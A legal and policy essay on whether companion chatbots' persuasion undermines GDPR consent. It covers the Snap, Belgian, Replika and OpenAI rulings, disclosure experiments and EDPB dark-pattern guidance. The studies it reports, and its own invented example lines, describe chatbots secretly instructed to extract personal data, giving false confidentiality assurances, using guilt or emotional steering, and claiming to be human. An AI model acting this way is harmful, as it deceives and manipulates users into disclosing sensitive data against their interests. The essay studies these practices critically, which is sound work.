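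The Cologne court could have decided the case on this narrower ground, because it had already found that Snap invited people to talk and used what they said. Instead, it held that intention does not matter, which extends the ruling to companies that do neither. A higher court may want to reconsider that part. Until then, companies can reduce the risk by not using free text for advertising or training, and by deleting sensitive details they do not need.

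### The Belgian decision: ordinary and sensitive chats

On 17 November 2026 the Belgian data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), announced a decision about an AI app on which people can create personalised chatbots. The APD did not name the company in its announcement. According to the complaint, the company had used people's personal data to train and run its chatbots without a valid legal basis.

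The authority divided the conversations into ordinary and sensitive data. For ordinary conversations, it accepted that the company could train its model on the basis of legitimate interests. It found that the company had a legitimate reason to make the chatbots' answers more coherent and relevant, and needed the data to do so. It also thought that chatbot users can reasonably expect their conversations to be used this way, and noted that the company had several safeguards in place.

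The company needed explicit consent to train its model on sensitive conversations and did not have it. The authority counts data as sensitive if they reveal someone's health, sexual orientation or religion, whether directly or by inference. It found that the company had not been open enough about how it used both ordinary and sensitive data, though the company had updated its privacy policy for ordinary data during the proceedings.

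The authority reprimanded the company but did not fine it. It gave the company four months to comply, after which the company must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two remaining breaches. The parties have 30 days to appeal, so the decision may still change.

The finding on ordinary chats is the more favourable one for operators. It does not conflict with the Cologne court's decision, because the two dealt with different uses. Users might expect an app to learn from their chats to give better answers, but not to choose advertisements based on them. The court also rejected legitimate interests mainly because Snap had not told users about them, a fault that a company can correct.

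The harder problem is separating the two kinds of data. Someone could infer a user's religion from a request for a recipe without pork, or a user's sexual orientation from a mention of a husband's birthday, though neither message is about those subjects. If the company cannot separate such messages from the rest, the rule from the Meta judgment would put the whole collection under Article 9, and the company could no longer rely on legitimate interests for any of it. To separate them, it would have to run software over every conversation, which would itself involve processing sensitive data.

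A company could avoid this by asking every user for explicit consent before training on any of their chats. It could also exclude whole conversations where a sensitive subject comes up, but it would lose much of what makes companion chats valuable for training. For the woman with multiple sclerosis, the Belgian decision means that the company could train on her complaints about the weather without asking her, but would need her explicit consent to train on any message that states or reveals her diagnosis.

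Users of some chatbots may also not expect their conversations to become training data. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot may assume that the company learns from them, but someone who talks to the same "friend" every night may think of the conversation as private, especially if the chatbot has said that it is. The Belgian authority based its view of what users expect on chatbot use in general, and its argument is weaker for a companion that presents itself as a confidant.

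### Replika and OpenAI in Italy

In February 2023, before either of these rulings, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, Luka Inc., to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Replika lets users create a virtual friend and give it the role of confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante later fined the company €5 million and ordered it to comply with the GDPR, as it announced in *AI*, a May 2025 press release.

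The main finding was that, when the authority blocked the app, Luka had not identified a legal basis for what it did with users' data. The company's privacy policy was also inadequate in several respects. Although Luka said Replika was not for minors, it did not check anyone's age, either at registration or later. The age checks it had since introduced still had flaws.

According to a summary of the decision in the EDPB's *AI*, Luka breached provisions on lawful and transparent processing, the legal basis, the information that a company owes its users, data minimisation, and the duty to build data protection into a service. The summary does not list Article 7, on the conditions for consent, or Article 9. So although Replika was presented as a therapist, the fine did not depend on whether users had told it about their health or agreed to anything. A company that has not decided on a legal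 basis is in breach whatever the quality of its users' consent.

The authority announced the fine in May 2025 but did not apply the additional penalty of publishing the order, because a legal challenge to the fine was already pending. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the language model behind Replika, including its risk assessments, the types of data it used and any steps it took to anonymise them. That investigation is closer to the question the Belgian authority later decided.

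In December 2024, the same authority announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI over ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI had used personal data to train the model without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not properly informed people. OpenAI said it would appeal, so the decision should not carry much weight by itself. Like the Replika fine, it concerned the company's legal basis and disclosures, and did not examine how ChatGPT talked to people.

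### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed a new exception to Article 9, the rule on sensitive data, for processing in the context of developing and operating an AI system or model.

To rely on the exception, the controller would have to take technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting special category data. If it still found such data in its training, testing or validation data, or in the model, it would have to remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it would instead have to prevent the system from using the data to produce answers or disclosing them to others. A related provision would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and people's unconditional right to object.

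This would help a company whose training data contain a few sensitive details that it tried to keep out. It would also address much of the lawyers' complaint about free-text fields, at least for AI, because it allows for some sensitive data getting through. The Belgian app's operator would be in an easier position too if it could show that it filtered users' chats.

The maker of a companion app would find the exception harder to use, because it is difficult to claim to be avoiding health data while a chatbot asks people about their sleep and moods and remembers the answers. The exception might not have helped Snap either. Choosing advertisements is hard to describe as operating an AI system, and a company that uses sensitive text to choose them is not trying to keep that text out.

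None of this is law yet, and while the European Parliament's negotiations are paused, the existing Article 9 continues to apply to sensitive chats.

### How far the rulings weighed the chatbot's persuasiveness

In the Snap case, Ramona Pop, the head of the consumer federation, said that My AI presents itself as a friend and that people come to trust it, which tempts them to reveal sensitive information. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights organisation, similarly wrote that a notice cannot replace consent, least of all when the chatbot's design encourages people to reveal as much as possible.

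The Cologne court accepted only a small part of this. It agreed that the greeting encouraged people to share personal information, but used this to show that the chat was likely to contain sensitive data and that Article 9 therefore applied. It did not find that the greeting impaired anyone's judgement or that a trusting relationship made users' choices less free. An invitation to ask all kinds of questions is a very mild form of influence. And since the court held that Article 9 applies whatever the company intends, its conclusion did not really depend on the greeting. It rejected "Okay" and legitimate interests because of the notice and what it left out, not because of anything My AI said in conversation.

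In its announcement, the Belgian authority distinguished between kinds of data but not kinds of conversation, so an ordinary message is treated the same whether the user volunteered it or the chatbot coaxed it out of her. Only the authority's remark about what users can reasonably expect leaves room for an argument about persuasion, because a chatbot that behaves like a friend may change those expectations.

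The Italian authority came closer to the subject when it blocked Replika in February 2023. It said the app's interaction with people's moods could increase the risks for users who were still growing up or emotionally vulnerable. But its concern was harm to these users, and it based the later fine on the missing legal basis, poor information for users and the lack of age checks.

The courts and authorities had no reason to consider whether persuasion made consent invalid, because in the cases of Snap, the Belgian app and Luka there was no consent to examine. The Cologne and Belgian rulings now give companies more reason to ask for explicit consent. A company could make a clear request and offer a real choice, but only after its chatbot had spent weeks winning the user's trust. If she then typed "I consent" and later complained, a court would have to decide whether those conversations had deprived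 her of a free choice.

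## Do people disclose more to a chatbot designed to draw them out?

A court would need to know how friendly conversations affect people before it could decide whether weeks of them had deprived someone of a free choice. Researchers have mostly studied this by counting what users reveal. In their experiments, people disclosed far more to chatbots that asked for personal information than to those that did not. Sympathy from a chatbot made people more comfortable and probably more truthful, but it did not always make them say more.

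### Older research on reciprocity

When one person confides something, the other often confides something in return. Psychologists call this reciprocity and have also found it between people and computers. According to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), Moon showed in 2000 that people revealed more about themselves after a computer had disclosed something first. Later studies found the same with chatbots, as long as their disclosures seemed relevant and appropriate.

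*Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on how companion chatbots should use what they remember, describes two of the later studies. Lee and colleagues ran a chatbot for three weeks and found that people opened up more deeply when it shared things about itself. Ho and colleagues found that talking about feelings affected people similarly whether they believed they were chatting with a person or a chatbot, although trained humans wrote all the replies.

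### A trial of twelve chatbots

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether an operator could exploit this kind of social habit to collect data. Two members of the team, Seymour and Such, had earlier studied spoken consent on Alexa. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three language models with four approaches to conversation. The team set each approach through the system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a model and that users normally do not see:

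- The benign version chatted and answered questions, with no instruction to collect anything.
- The direct version openly asked for personal information throughout the conversation.
- The user-benefits version first gave users something useful, such as book suggestions, and then asked for personal information.
- The reciprocal version also helped and then asked, but it responded with sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, accepted users' feelings without judging them and assured them of confidentiality.

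The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and earned $4 for about 20 minutes. All of them had used chatbots before. The researchers told them only that the study was about their experience of chatting with a chatbot. Each person had one conversation, on any topic they liked, and then answered questions about privacy and trust. The researchers explained the study's full purpose at the end.

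Software searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. A researcher coded 60 conversations by hand to check the software, and the two sets of results agreed closely (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each person's score was the number of items found, so a hobby counted as much as an illness.

All three data-collecting versions obtained significantly more personal information than the benign one, most of whose users revealed almost nothing. The direct and user-benefits versions obtained similar amounts, and the reciprocal version obtained less, even though all three asked about equally often. People shared their age, hobbies and country most often, and their health conditions and income less often.

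The comparison with the benign version mostly measures the effect of asking. That version rarely requested personal information in about 85 per cent of its conversations, so its users had little reason to mention their age or nationality. People usually answered when a chatbot asked, and sympathetic replies did not increase the number of answers.

### Fewer false details and less perceived risk

The team nevertheless calls reciprocity the "clear winner", because its users worried less and were less likely to say they had given false or incomplete information than users of the direct and user-benefits versions. One user of those versions asked the chatbot to call them "Knight", and another would say only that they came from a small city.

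The researchers checked some of these reports against the details participants had given Prolific and confirmed 40 cases of false information. Of these, 16 involved the direct version, 17 the user-benefits version, four the reciprocal version and three the benign one. These people had already given Prolific the true details, which suggests that they treated the chatbot much as they would a real one they did not trust.

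The software counted false items along with true ones, so the totals overstate how much accurate information the direct and user-benefits versions collected. The size of the overstatement is unknown because the researchers could check only a few facts that Prolific held, such as age, gender and country. The reciprocal version may have collected about as much accurate information as the others, or it may still have collected less.

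Users also saw more privacy risk in the direct and user-benefits versions and thought they asked for too much. They expressed discomfort with the questions in about a third of conversations with the direct version and 19 per cent of those with the user-benefits version. One said they felt interrogated. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version. Its users trusted it as much as others trusted the benign one, and found its questions just as relevant and justified. One compared it to chatting with a friend on a messaging app. A few disliked its stories about other people, which they found inauthentic.

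The reciprocal approach combined sympathy with an assurance of confidentiality, so the trial cannot show which part reassured people. The assurance would be false if the operator were secretly collecting data. A sympathetic chatbot that was honest about its operator might have reassured people less.

Users disclosed significantly more to the largest model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, than to the two smaller ones. Its users were more likely to think that it asked for too much, partly because it often asked several questions at once, but they did not trust it less or see more risk. One of the smaller models, from the French company Mistral, tended to stop asking after the first few exchanges.

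### Chatbots compared with a form

Companies usually ask for personal details on a form, so the researchers tested one as well. They showed another 50 people a page that offered a more personalised chat in return for details such as age, income and religion. They told them that answering was optional and gave them one button for providing data and another for continuing without it. Only 12 of the 50 (24 per cent) provided anything. Three filled in every field, and all three gave false information.

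For comparison, the researchers used the user-benefits and reciprocal versions running on the largest model, to which 39 of 40 people and 40 of 43 people disclosed personal information. On average, people answered 84 and 88 per cent of these chatbots' personal questions. They also told the chatbots more than the form had room for. One person who asked for honeymoon advice described meeting their partner at 16 and said that their mother still opposed the marriage. On the form, people gave only three free-text answers, one of which was "I like country music".

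The gap is large, but the comparison somewhat favors the chatbots. The team chose the two chatbots that had collected the most information, and separately recruited the people who saw the form. The form also listed all its questions before people had received any help, while chatbot users got one or a few questions at a time, often after a useful answer.

The result is still relevant to consent. The form resembled the kind of consent request the GDPR expects, since it was separate from the conversation and easy to refuse, and three-quarters of people refused. The chatbots' users could also refuse, but they had to interrupt a conversation to do so.

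The trial has other limits. Each person had only one conversation, and some may have trusted the chatbot because a university ran the study. The researchers used open models that they could run on their own computers, all of which are now old. The chatbots elicited disclosures but never asked people to consent to the use of their data, so the trial cannot show whether a sympathetic chatbot would also persuade more people to type "I consent".

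### A smaller experiment with persuasive tactics

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University in Beijing made a stricter comparison in *Power of Words*, where every chatbot tried to obtain private information. They had 84 people chat about study, work and everyday life. Some of the chatbots used persuasive tactics, such as suggesting that other people shared the user's habits or problems, and the others did not.

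When the chatbots sought a particular kind of information, such as financial details, those with persuasive tactics obtained at least one item in 61.7 per cent of conversations, compared with 20.2 per cent for those without. Elsewhere the paper gives 32.7 per cent for the chatbots without tactics, so the tactics either tripled the success rate or nearly doubled it. The most successful chatbot adapted its tactics to each user and succeeded in 73.3 per cent of conversations.

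Users did not rate this adaptive chatbot as less trustworthy or less satisfying than the one without tactics. When the chatbots collected any personal information, users rated the adaptive one higher on both. Many assumed it needed the information to help them properly.

These percentages are fairly uncertain. Each person had nine conversations, but the researchers divided 84 people among 14 versions of the experiment, or about six for each. Most participants were young, and many were students with a technical background. The researchers also did not check whether the information was true, although participants said afterwards that it was. That gap is significant given the false names in the London trial.

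Some of the tactics were also plain deception. One participant gave a phone number to a chatbot that offered to send study reminders, but the service did not exist. A court could find fault with that without deciding whether persuasion alone invalidates consent.

### Listening, pacing and voice

Designers can make a chatbot seem more attentive without giving it new questions. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) describes a chatbot that timed its replies to suit the conversation, as a good listener might. Its users disclosed significantly more about their feelings and exchanged more messages with it than a comparison group did. Their messages were about 20 words long instead of 18, which was not a statistically significant difference. Some users would have preferred quicker replies.

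Studies of robots have found weaker effects. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), the main test found no significant increase in disclosure to a robot that gave signs of listening, though another analysis found a small upward trend in disclosure of information and feelings. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) reports that people told a robot more when it prompted them directly, but did not become more open in the rest of the interaction. Some doubted that what the robot said about itself was genuine. As in the London trial, asking seems to have affected disclosure more than seeming friendly did.

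People may disclose more to a chatbot when they type than when they speak. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. Those who typed disclosed the most. The researchers suggest that typing feels more private, especially when other people are nearby.

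The engaging voice drew out more information and thoughts than the neutral one, but no more feelings. The researchers used a language model to score the disclosures and describe this part of the work as exploratory. A model also classed about 14 per cent of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, for example by missing signs of discomfort, compared with 3 per cent in text. So the engaging voice may have been pushier than the text version without drawing out more.

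In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), a few participants said they used only text because voice conversations absorbed them and made them reveal things they hadn't meant to.

### Memory and longer relationships

Companion chatbots also remember what people have told them, or at least say they do. This might relieve the woman with multiple sclerosis, or it might make her more careful.

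Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) compared the two reactions in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. In their study, 127 people talked either to a "friendly companion" that promised to remember them or to a "friendly stranger" that promised to forget them. Each person had two sessions about a day apart, one about loneliness and relationships and the other about hobbies.

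When the questions about loneliness came first, people rated their comfort with the companion at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, against about 5.9 for the stranger. The difference disappeared when the chatbot had asked about hobbies the day before. One participant said that starting with books and music had made it easier to open up later. Neither version led to significantly longer or more honest answers.

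The stranger's promise to forget was not entirely true. The researchers stored what people typed in both versions for technical checks and word counts, though they did not read it. As in the London trial, part of the reassurance came from an inaccurate statement about what happened to the data. A company could offer the same reassurance truthfully by deleting the messages.

A chatbot's memory has had little effect on how much people disclose over a few days. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's used survey answers, and a control group's used only the current chat.

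People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and reported deeper conversations as the days passed, but memory did not increase either effect. The number of disclosures the researchers counted in the messages rose somewhat faster with memory. The average was 3.34, against 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People whose chatbot had memory may therefore have shared slightly more without noticing, but the count was an exploratory analysis and the effect was small.

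These chatbots were also not designed to draw people out. When the model heightened the emotional content of some pilot conversations, the researchers changed its instructions to prevent this. A commercial companion chatbot may instead heighten emotion, and people may use one for months or years.

Evidence on longer relationships comes mostly from users' own accounts. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), many users of companion chatbots said they had revealed more over time. Several said the chatbot's friendliness, attention or casual tone had loosened their usual limits on what they shared. One felt that their companion was more like a person, while ChatGPT was a "very intelligent box" for putting information into. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* said they shared more when a chatbot seemed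 empathetic, and some had told one about grief or trauma.

These accounts fit the idea that people disclose more as they come to trust a chatbot. But people who want to talk about their grief may be more likely to seek out an empathetic chatbot, and interviews cannot separate the two explanations.

### Regret and impaired judgement

Akbulut's team asked participants whether they regretted sharing information, and the groups with personalised chatbots did not differ significantly from the control group. This counts against the idea that a chatbot's memory soon leads to regret. Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the result does not show how much people regret confiding in chatbots in general.

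The two trials of data-collecting chatbots offer indirect evidence. Both teams told participants afterwards what the chatbots had done and let them have their data removed. Nobody in the Beijing experiment explicitly asked for removal. In London, the researchers excluded 98 of the 600 people who completed the survey for failing attention checks, barely talking to the chatbot or answering carelessly. They mention nobody who withdrew after learning the truth. But these people had confided in a university for an hour or less. Someone who learned that a company had used her diagnosis to choose advertisements might feel differently.

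The evidence is mixed on whether people kept their judgement. Some clearly did. They refused questions, gave vague answers or invented names, and one participant in Beijing would not reveal a work password because company policy forbade it. In London, most of the confirmed lies went to the chatbots that asked bluntly, while users of the reciprocal version saw little risk in a chatbot that was collecting their data. Its sympathy may have made them less alert, or they may have judged that their age and hobbies were harmless and answered as they would answer a polite stranger.

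Some users described pressure. A participant in Beijing found it hard to refuse because the chatbot was so enthusiastic. In the 2026 study of perceived empathy, one person felt manipulated when the chatbot responded to their frustration rather than the problem behind it. These remarks show that sympathy can feel like pressure, but they don't show how often it does or whether it changes what people decide.

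*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) came closer to measuring an effect on people's thinking. In its experiment, chatbots secretly steered users towards goals that served the operator, including extracting data. The researchers measured how far users' beliefs shifted, but not what users disclosed.

None of these experiments included a direct test, which would have a chatbot ask people to agree to a specific use of their data after either a sympathetic or a neutral conversation. Researchers would then check what people understood and whether they would agree again once they knew how the chatbot worked.

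## When does persuasion make consent invalid?

Persuasion affects the validity of consent when it takes away a person's free choice. The GDPR has no formula for deciding when a chatbot has done that. As of December 2026, no court or data protection authority appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's emotional influence makes consent invalid, and the Snap, Replika and Belgian cases concerned other issues. Any answer has to come from the wording of the GDPR, regulators' guidance written with other technologies in mind, and legal and philosophical ideas about improper influence.

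### What "freely given" rules out

The GDPR's introductory recitals help to interpret its rules but are not rules themselves. Under Recital 42, consent is not freely given if a person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment. Under Recital 43, a controller should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance between it and the person. Under the same recital, consent is presumed not to be free if the controller bundles purposes it could have separated, or makes a service depend on consent the service does not need.

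Neither recital mentions persuasion, but the EDPB reads Article 7(4) broadly enough to cover it. That article requires authorities to consider, "inter alia" (among other things), whether a service is conditional on consent to data processing it does not need. The EDPB concludes from "inter alia" that other kinds of pressure count too, and bases its test of "inappropriate pressure or influence" on this reading.

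Under this test, the influence must be inappropriate and must prevent a free choice. If a chatbot tells a lie that makes no difference to the user's decision, only the first condition is met. But a few pages later the EDPB uses stricter language, saying that consent is not free if there is "any element of compulsion, pressure or inability to exercise free will". On that wording, one pushy message might be enough, even if the user would have agreed anyway. The EDPB does not explain how the two statements fit together. A court would probably look for some effect on the decision, since otherwise almost any enthusiastic request would invalidate the consent.

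The controller must show that the user consented, which includes showing that she had a real choice. She does not have to prove that the chatbot overpowered her. If the transcript contains a guilt-inducing plea just before her "yes", the controller has to explain why the plea did not deprive her of that choice.

### Imbalance, conditions and the cost of saying no

The clearest imbalances of power involve public authorities and employers, but even they can sometimes obtain valid consent. In one EDPB example, a municipality offers to email residents about roadworks. Residents who decline can read the same updates on its website, so consent is freely given. In another, an employer lets a film crew into an office and gives anyone who doesn't want to appear an equivalent desk elsewhere. In both cases, people can refuse without being disadvantaged.

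The better argument for an imbalance of power between a companion app and its users is based on dependence, since the app lacks the power of an employer or public authority. A footnote in the EDPB's consent guidelines recalls older guidance that freedom to consent may be limited when someone depends on the controller, which can be due to "the nature of the relationship or to special circumstances". The authorities had employment and public bodies in mind, but the words could also cover a user who talks to the same chatbot every night and has nobody else to confide in. No authority has yet applied them that way.

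The company also knows a great deal about the user, while she cannot see the instructions it has given the chatbot. Courts may take such differences into account. In the *Meta* case of July 2023, the Court of Justice held that a company's dominant market position does not by itself make users' consent invalid, but is an important factor in deciding whether it is valid.

On conditionality, the Court held in the same case that users must be able to refuse processing that the service does not need and still use the service. The company must offer them an equivalent alternative, for a reasonable fee if necessary. The EDPB adds that a company cannot point to a competitor's product as the alternative. This matters especially for companion apps, because another company's chatbot would not have the same character or remember the same conversations.

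A chatbot can also create a condition that the company never wrote into its terms. Suppose it tells the woman with multiple sclerosis, "We can only really go on talking if you let me remember this." The app would keep working if she refused, but she does not know that. She is in a similar position to the Orange România customers, whose contract could mislead them into thinking that they could not get a phone subscription without consenting.

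The EDPB's examples of detriment are mostly practical, such as extra costs or a worse service. Losing a bonus, like the fashion retailer's tailored discounts, does not count. It is less clear whether a chatbot expressing disappointment is a detriment. A slightly cooler reply from a customer service bot hardly affects what the user came for. But people use companion apps for warmth, so a companion chatbot that becomes distant after a refusal is providing a worse service. The company would have trouble calling the earlier warmth a bonus, because it offered that warmth before asking for anything.

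### Deceptive design in conversation

Data protection authorities have written in more detail about pressure applied through design, known as dark patterns. The main text is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023). The French data protection authority, the CNIL, has condensed these patterns into sixteen, grouped in six categories, in its *Typology of deceptive patterns practices* (2026).

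The guidelines apply directly to social media, which would include a chatbot built into Snapchat or Instagram. For other services, they apply only by analogy. The EDPB notes that variations of the same patterns occur in shops, games and apps, and that some of its observations may apply to voice interfaces. It also separates patterns in the wording from patterns in the display. A chat window has few buttons and colours, so any such patterns there would be mostly in the wording.

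The chatbot behaviour in this table is invented to illustrate the EDPB's categories.

| Category | Meaning | What it could look like in a chat | Main problem for consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overloading | Wearing people down with requests, information or options | After a refusal, the chatbot asks to store the user's health details again on each of the next three evenings | Not freely given |
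| Skipping | Leading people to forget about data protection | "We keep this for two years. Now, tell me about your sister!" | Not informed |
| Stirring | Appealing to emotions or using visual nudges | "I'd feel so much closer to you if I could remember this." | Not freely given |
| Obstructing | Making information or controls hard to reach | The user asks the chatbot to delete her health record, and it keeps asking her why | Hard to withdraw |
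| Fickle | Inconsistent or confusing design | "Forget that" deletes the record in text but does nothing in voice mode | Hard to withdraw |
| Left in the dark | Hiding information or leaving people unsure | "Only people who care about you will see this." | Not informed or specific |

#### Emotional steering

Emotional steering is a form of stirring. The designer presents information in a way that makes people feel good, safe or rewarded, or anxious, guilty or punished, so that they are likely to act against their own data protection interests. In the EDPB's first example, a social network asks for the user's location by calling them a "lone wolf" and saying that sharing makes the world a better place. In the second, it urges new users to describe their "amazing" selves straight away.

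The EDPB criticises both messages, but it does not say that they invalidate consent to sharing a location or a description. It links emotional steering to invalid consent only in a third example. A user who hesitates to upload a photo clicks on a question mark, expecting help, but sees a joke about not needing to go to the hairdresser and another invitation to upload. The EDPB considers the resulting consent neither informed nor freely given, and adds that emotion has "a strong influence on the legitimacy of consent". But the user also received no information about what would happen to the photo, which would have been enough to invalidate the consent. So the example does not settle whether emotional steering can invalidate consent when the user is fully informed.

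Two of the EDPB's remarks suggest that the effect could be stronger in a chat. It thinks emotional steering works better when the platform uses data it already holds. A social network has to infer that someone feels like a lone wolf, whereas a companion chatbot may have a record of a user saying she is afraid of losing her job. The EDPB also thinks people are easier to steer midway through or near the end of a sign-up process, when they have already put in time and want to finish. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for three months has put in far more time than a sign-up process takes.

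The guidelines are also harder to apply to a companion chatbot because emotional language runs through the whole conversation, and most of it has nothing to do with data. A user who describes a frightening hospital appointment wants a warm reply. On a sign-up form, by contrast, a line about lone wolves is out of place, and a regulator can object to it without objecting to the form.

One workable distinction is whether the emotion bears on the decision about data. "That sounds frightening" responds to her account of the appointment, while "It would mean so much to me if you let me keep this" gives her an emotional reason to agree to storage. The EDPB recommends that companies explain the consequences of giving or withdrawing consent neutrally. A company can do that in one message, even if the rest of the conversation is not neutral.

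This leaves the harder case of a neutral request that follows weeks of warm conversation. In comments on the draft guidelines, Botes, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) raised the need for criteria or measurable thresholds to assess whether a design is lawful. The final version has none for emotional steering, and the EDPB leaves breaches to be assessed case by case, so companies have no set limit on warmth to follow.

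#### Continuous prompting

Continuous prompting is easier to recognise. The EDPB describes a social network that asks for a phone number at every login, even after the user has refused. People tire of refusing and are likely to give in. In a variation, the network asks several times during sign-up, each time saying the number is for account security, and doesn't mention that an email address would also work.

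A chatbot can make repeated requests less obvious by changing the wording each time. On Monday it might offer to remember a user's diagnosis, and she declines. On Wednesday, when she mentions being tired, it remarks that it could give better advice if it knew her history. On Friday it asks whether she has thought any more about the memory feature. Each message is mild, and a reviewer who read only Friday's would see no pressure. To avoid this, a company has to record the refusal and keep the model from raising the subject again.

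A company can have good reason to ask for consent again. It needs new consent for a new purpose, and a user may want to reconsider after her circumstances change. Asking again becomes a problem when neither the purpose nor her circumstances have changed.

The EDPB also objects to asking people to confirm a refusal but not an agreement. In its example, people who skip an optional field see a pop-up asking "Are you sure?", and those who fill it in see nothing. It considers this unfair because only those who refuse have to defend their choice. A chatbot that replies to a refusal with "Are you sure? I only want to help" does the same thing, and its second question mainly helps the company collect data. The two-step procedure that the EDPB suggests for medical data instead asks people to confirm after they agree, which protects them from consenting hastily.

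Both patterns breach the duty in Article 5 to process data fairly, which applies even if the consent is valid. An authority could therefore act against a manipulative chat without deciding whether the user consented freely.

### Three ways of asking

Suppose a company uses one of the three approaches from the London trial: blunt questions, help followed by questions, or sympathy combined with stories. It then asks the woman with multiple sclerosis for consent to store her diagnosis. Suppose also that the request is complete and accurate, so the only doubt is whether she consents freely.

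#### Direct questions

A direct request is the safest of the three. If the app asks once, explains why and accepts her answer, she knows what the company wants and can decide. Blunt questions may annoy her, as they did many people in the London trial, but discomfort doesn't take away her freedom to choose.

A user's consent may be invalid if an app asks for it in a rush of other questions, or if she reasonably thinks she must answer before the chat can continue. It is invalid if the app actually shuts her out when she refuses, or keeps asking until she gives in.

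#### Help first and questions after

People often feel they owe something to someone who has helped them. Shops rely on this when they hand out free samples, and few people would say it makes the purchase invalid. If the chatbot finishes helping the woman write to her employer about shorter hours and then asks to remember her diagnosis, her consent is probably valid, because she already has the letter and loses nothing by refusing.

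The validity of consent is doubtful if a chatbot asks for it halfway through a task. For a user who has spent twenty minutes on a letter due tomorrow, agreeing is the quickest way to get back to writing. The EDPB predicts similar behaviour during sign-up, where people agree to things in order to finish. If the chatbot withholds the last paragraph until she consents to data processing that isn't needed to write the letter, the consent is invalid because the service was made conditional on it.

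The company may need the diagnosis while it writes the letter, since the letter is about her illness, and Article 7(4) does not prevent a company from asking for data that a service requires. But the company doesn't need to store the diagnosis for a year afterwards.

#### Sympathy and apparent sharing

This approach is the hardest to judge because the usual signs of pressure are missing, as they were in the London trial. Her consent is probably valid if the app makes its request in neutral words, separately from the chatbot's comforting messages, and the chatbot is as kind to her after a refusal as before.

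Her consent becomes doubtful when the same character that has been comforting her asks for it directly after she has described something painful. It is more doubtful if the chatbot has appeared to confide in her, for example by saying that it, too, knows what it is like to be exhausted and to hide it. The chatbot has no illness to hide, so the exchange is one-sided, but she may still feel that it would be rude to hold back. The EDPB's list of what a person must know before consenting does not include whether the chatbot's stories are true. A company would say that users understand a companion's stories as fiction.

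Consent is invalid if the chatbot gives her a false reason to agree, such as saying that she can trust it because it is a real nurse, or that nobody else will ever see the record. It is also very likely invalid if the chatbot uses guilt, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that said it would feel "abandoned" if she made it forget.

### Friendliness as ordinary persuasion

On one view, most of these worries are exaggerated, because a friendly tone is ordinary persuasion that an adult can refuse. Doctors with a good bedside manner learn more from their patients, and charities train fundraisers to be likeable, but nobody treats the patient's or donor's agreement as invalid for that reason. It would be odd for the law to trust consent given on an impersonal form more than consent given in a friendly conversation. It would also be condescending to tell a woman who wants her companion to remember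 her illness that she cannot really mean it.

Many philosophers have thought that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein more cautiously calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. By this standard, a chatbot that accurately explains what it will store and why that might be useful has not manipulated the user, however friendly it is. The EDPB's main test is similar in that, to make consent invalid, an influence must prevent the user from exercising their free will.

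But someone can manipulate a person by giving her reasons, as the philosopher Moti Gorin argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014). A chatbot could truthfully describe the advantages of sharing data and omit the disadvantages, choose the advantages that matter most to this user, and raise them when she is most receptive. Each sentence would appeal to her reason, but the chatbot would have selected what to say to serve the company.

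The comparison with human persuaders is also weaker than it looks. A fundraiser works limited hours and a doctor has professional duties towards the patient, whereas the chatbot is always available, has a record of what worked last time and serves whatever aims its operator gave it. Adults can generally refuse a friendly request, but that doesn't show that a particular user could refuse the chatbot. Even so, the argument does refute the claim that warmth alone invalidates consent. The GDPR does not prohibit companies from being friendly, and in the trials many people turned down chatbots that tried hard to win them over.

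### Simulated friendship as improper influence

Others object to the friendship itself, because the company produces it and profits from it. The German digital rights organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie argues in *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026) that the provider earns more when the emotional bond is closer. In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, people who complained about Chai Research, maker of the companion chatbot Chai, argue that such companies often build their business on maximising emotional engagement.

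Some companion chatbots also mislead users about what they are. In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked several whether they were human, and reported their answers in *The Ticker Tape*. One character on Character.AI said yes, and another, playing Oscar Wilde, said it was "quite human". A chatbot on the companion app Nastia said it was not human, but claimed to feel "very much alive".

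Consistent with this view, *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in the way someone makes decisions. The woman with multiple sclerosis knows that she is using an app, but she doesn't know whether it has been instructed to bring up her health, or whether a test showed that people agree more often after a compliment. If she knew, she might answer differently.

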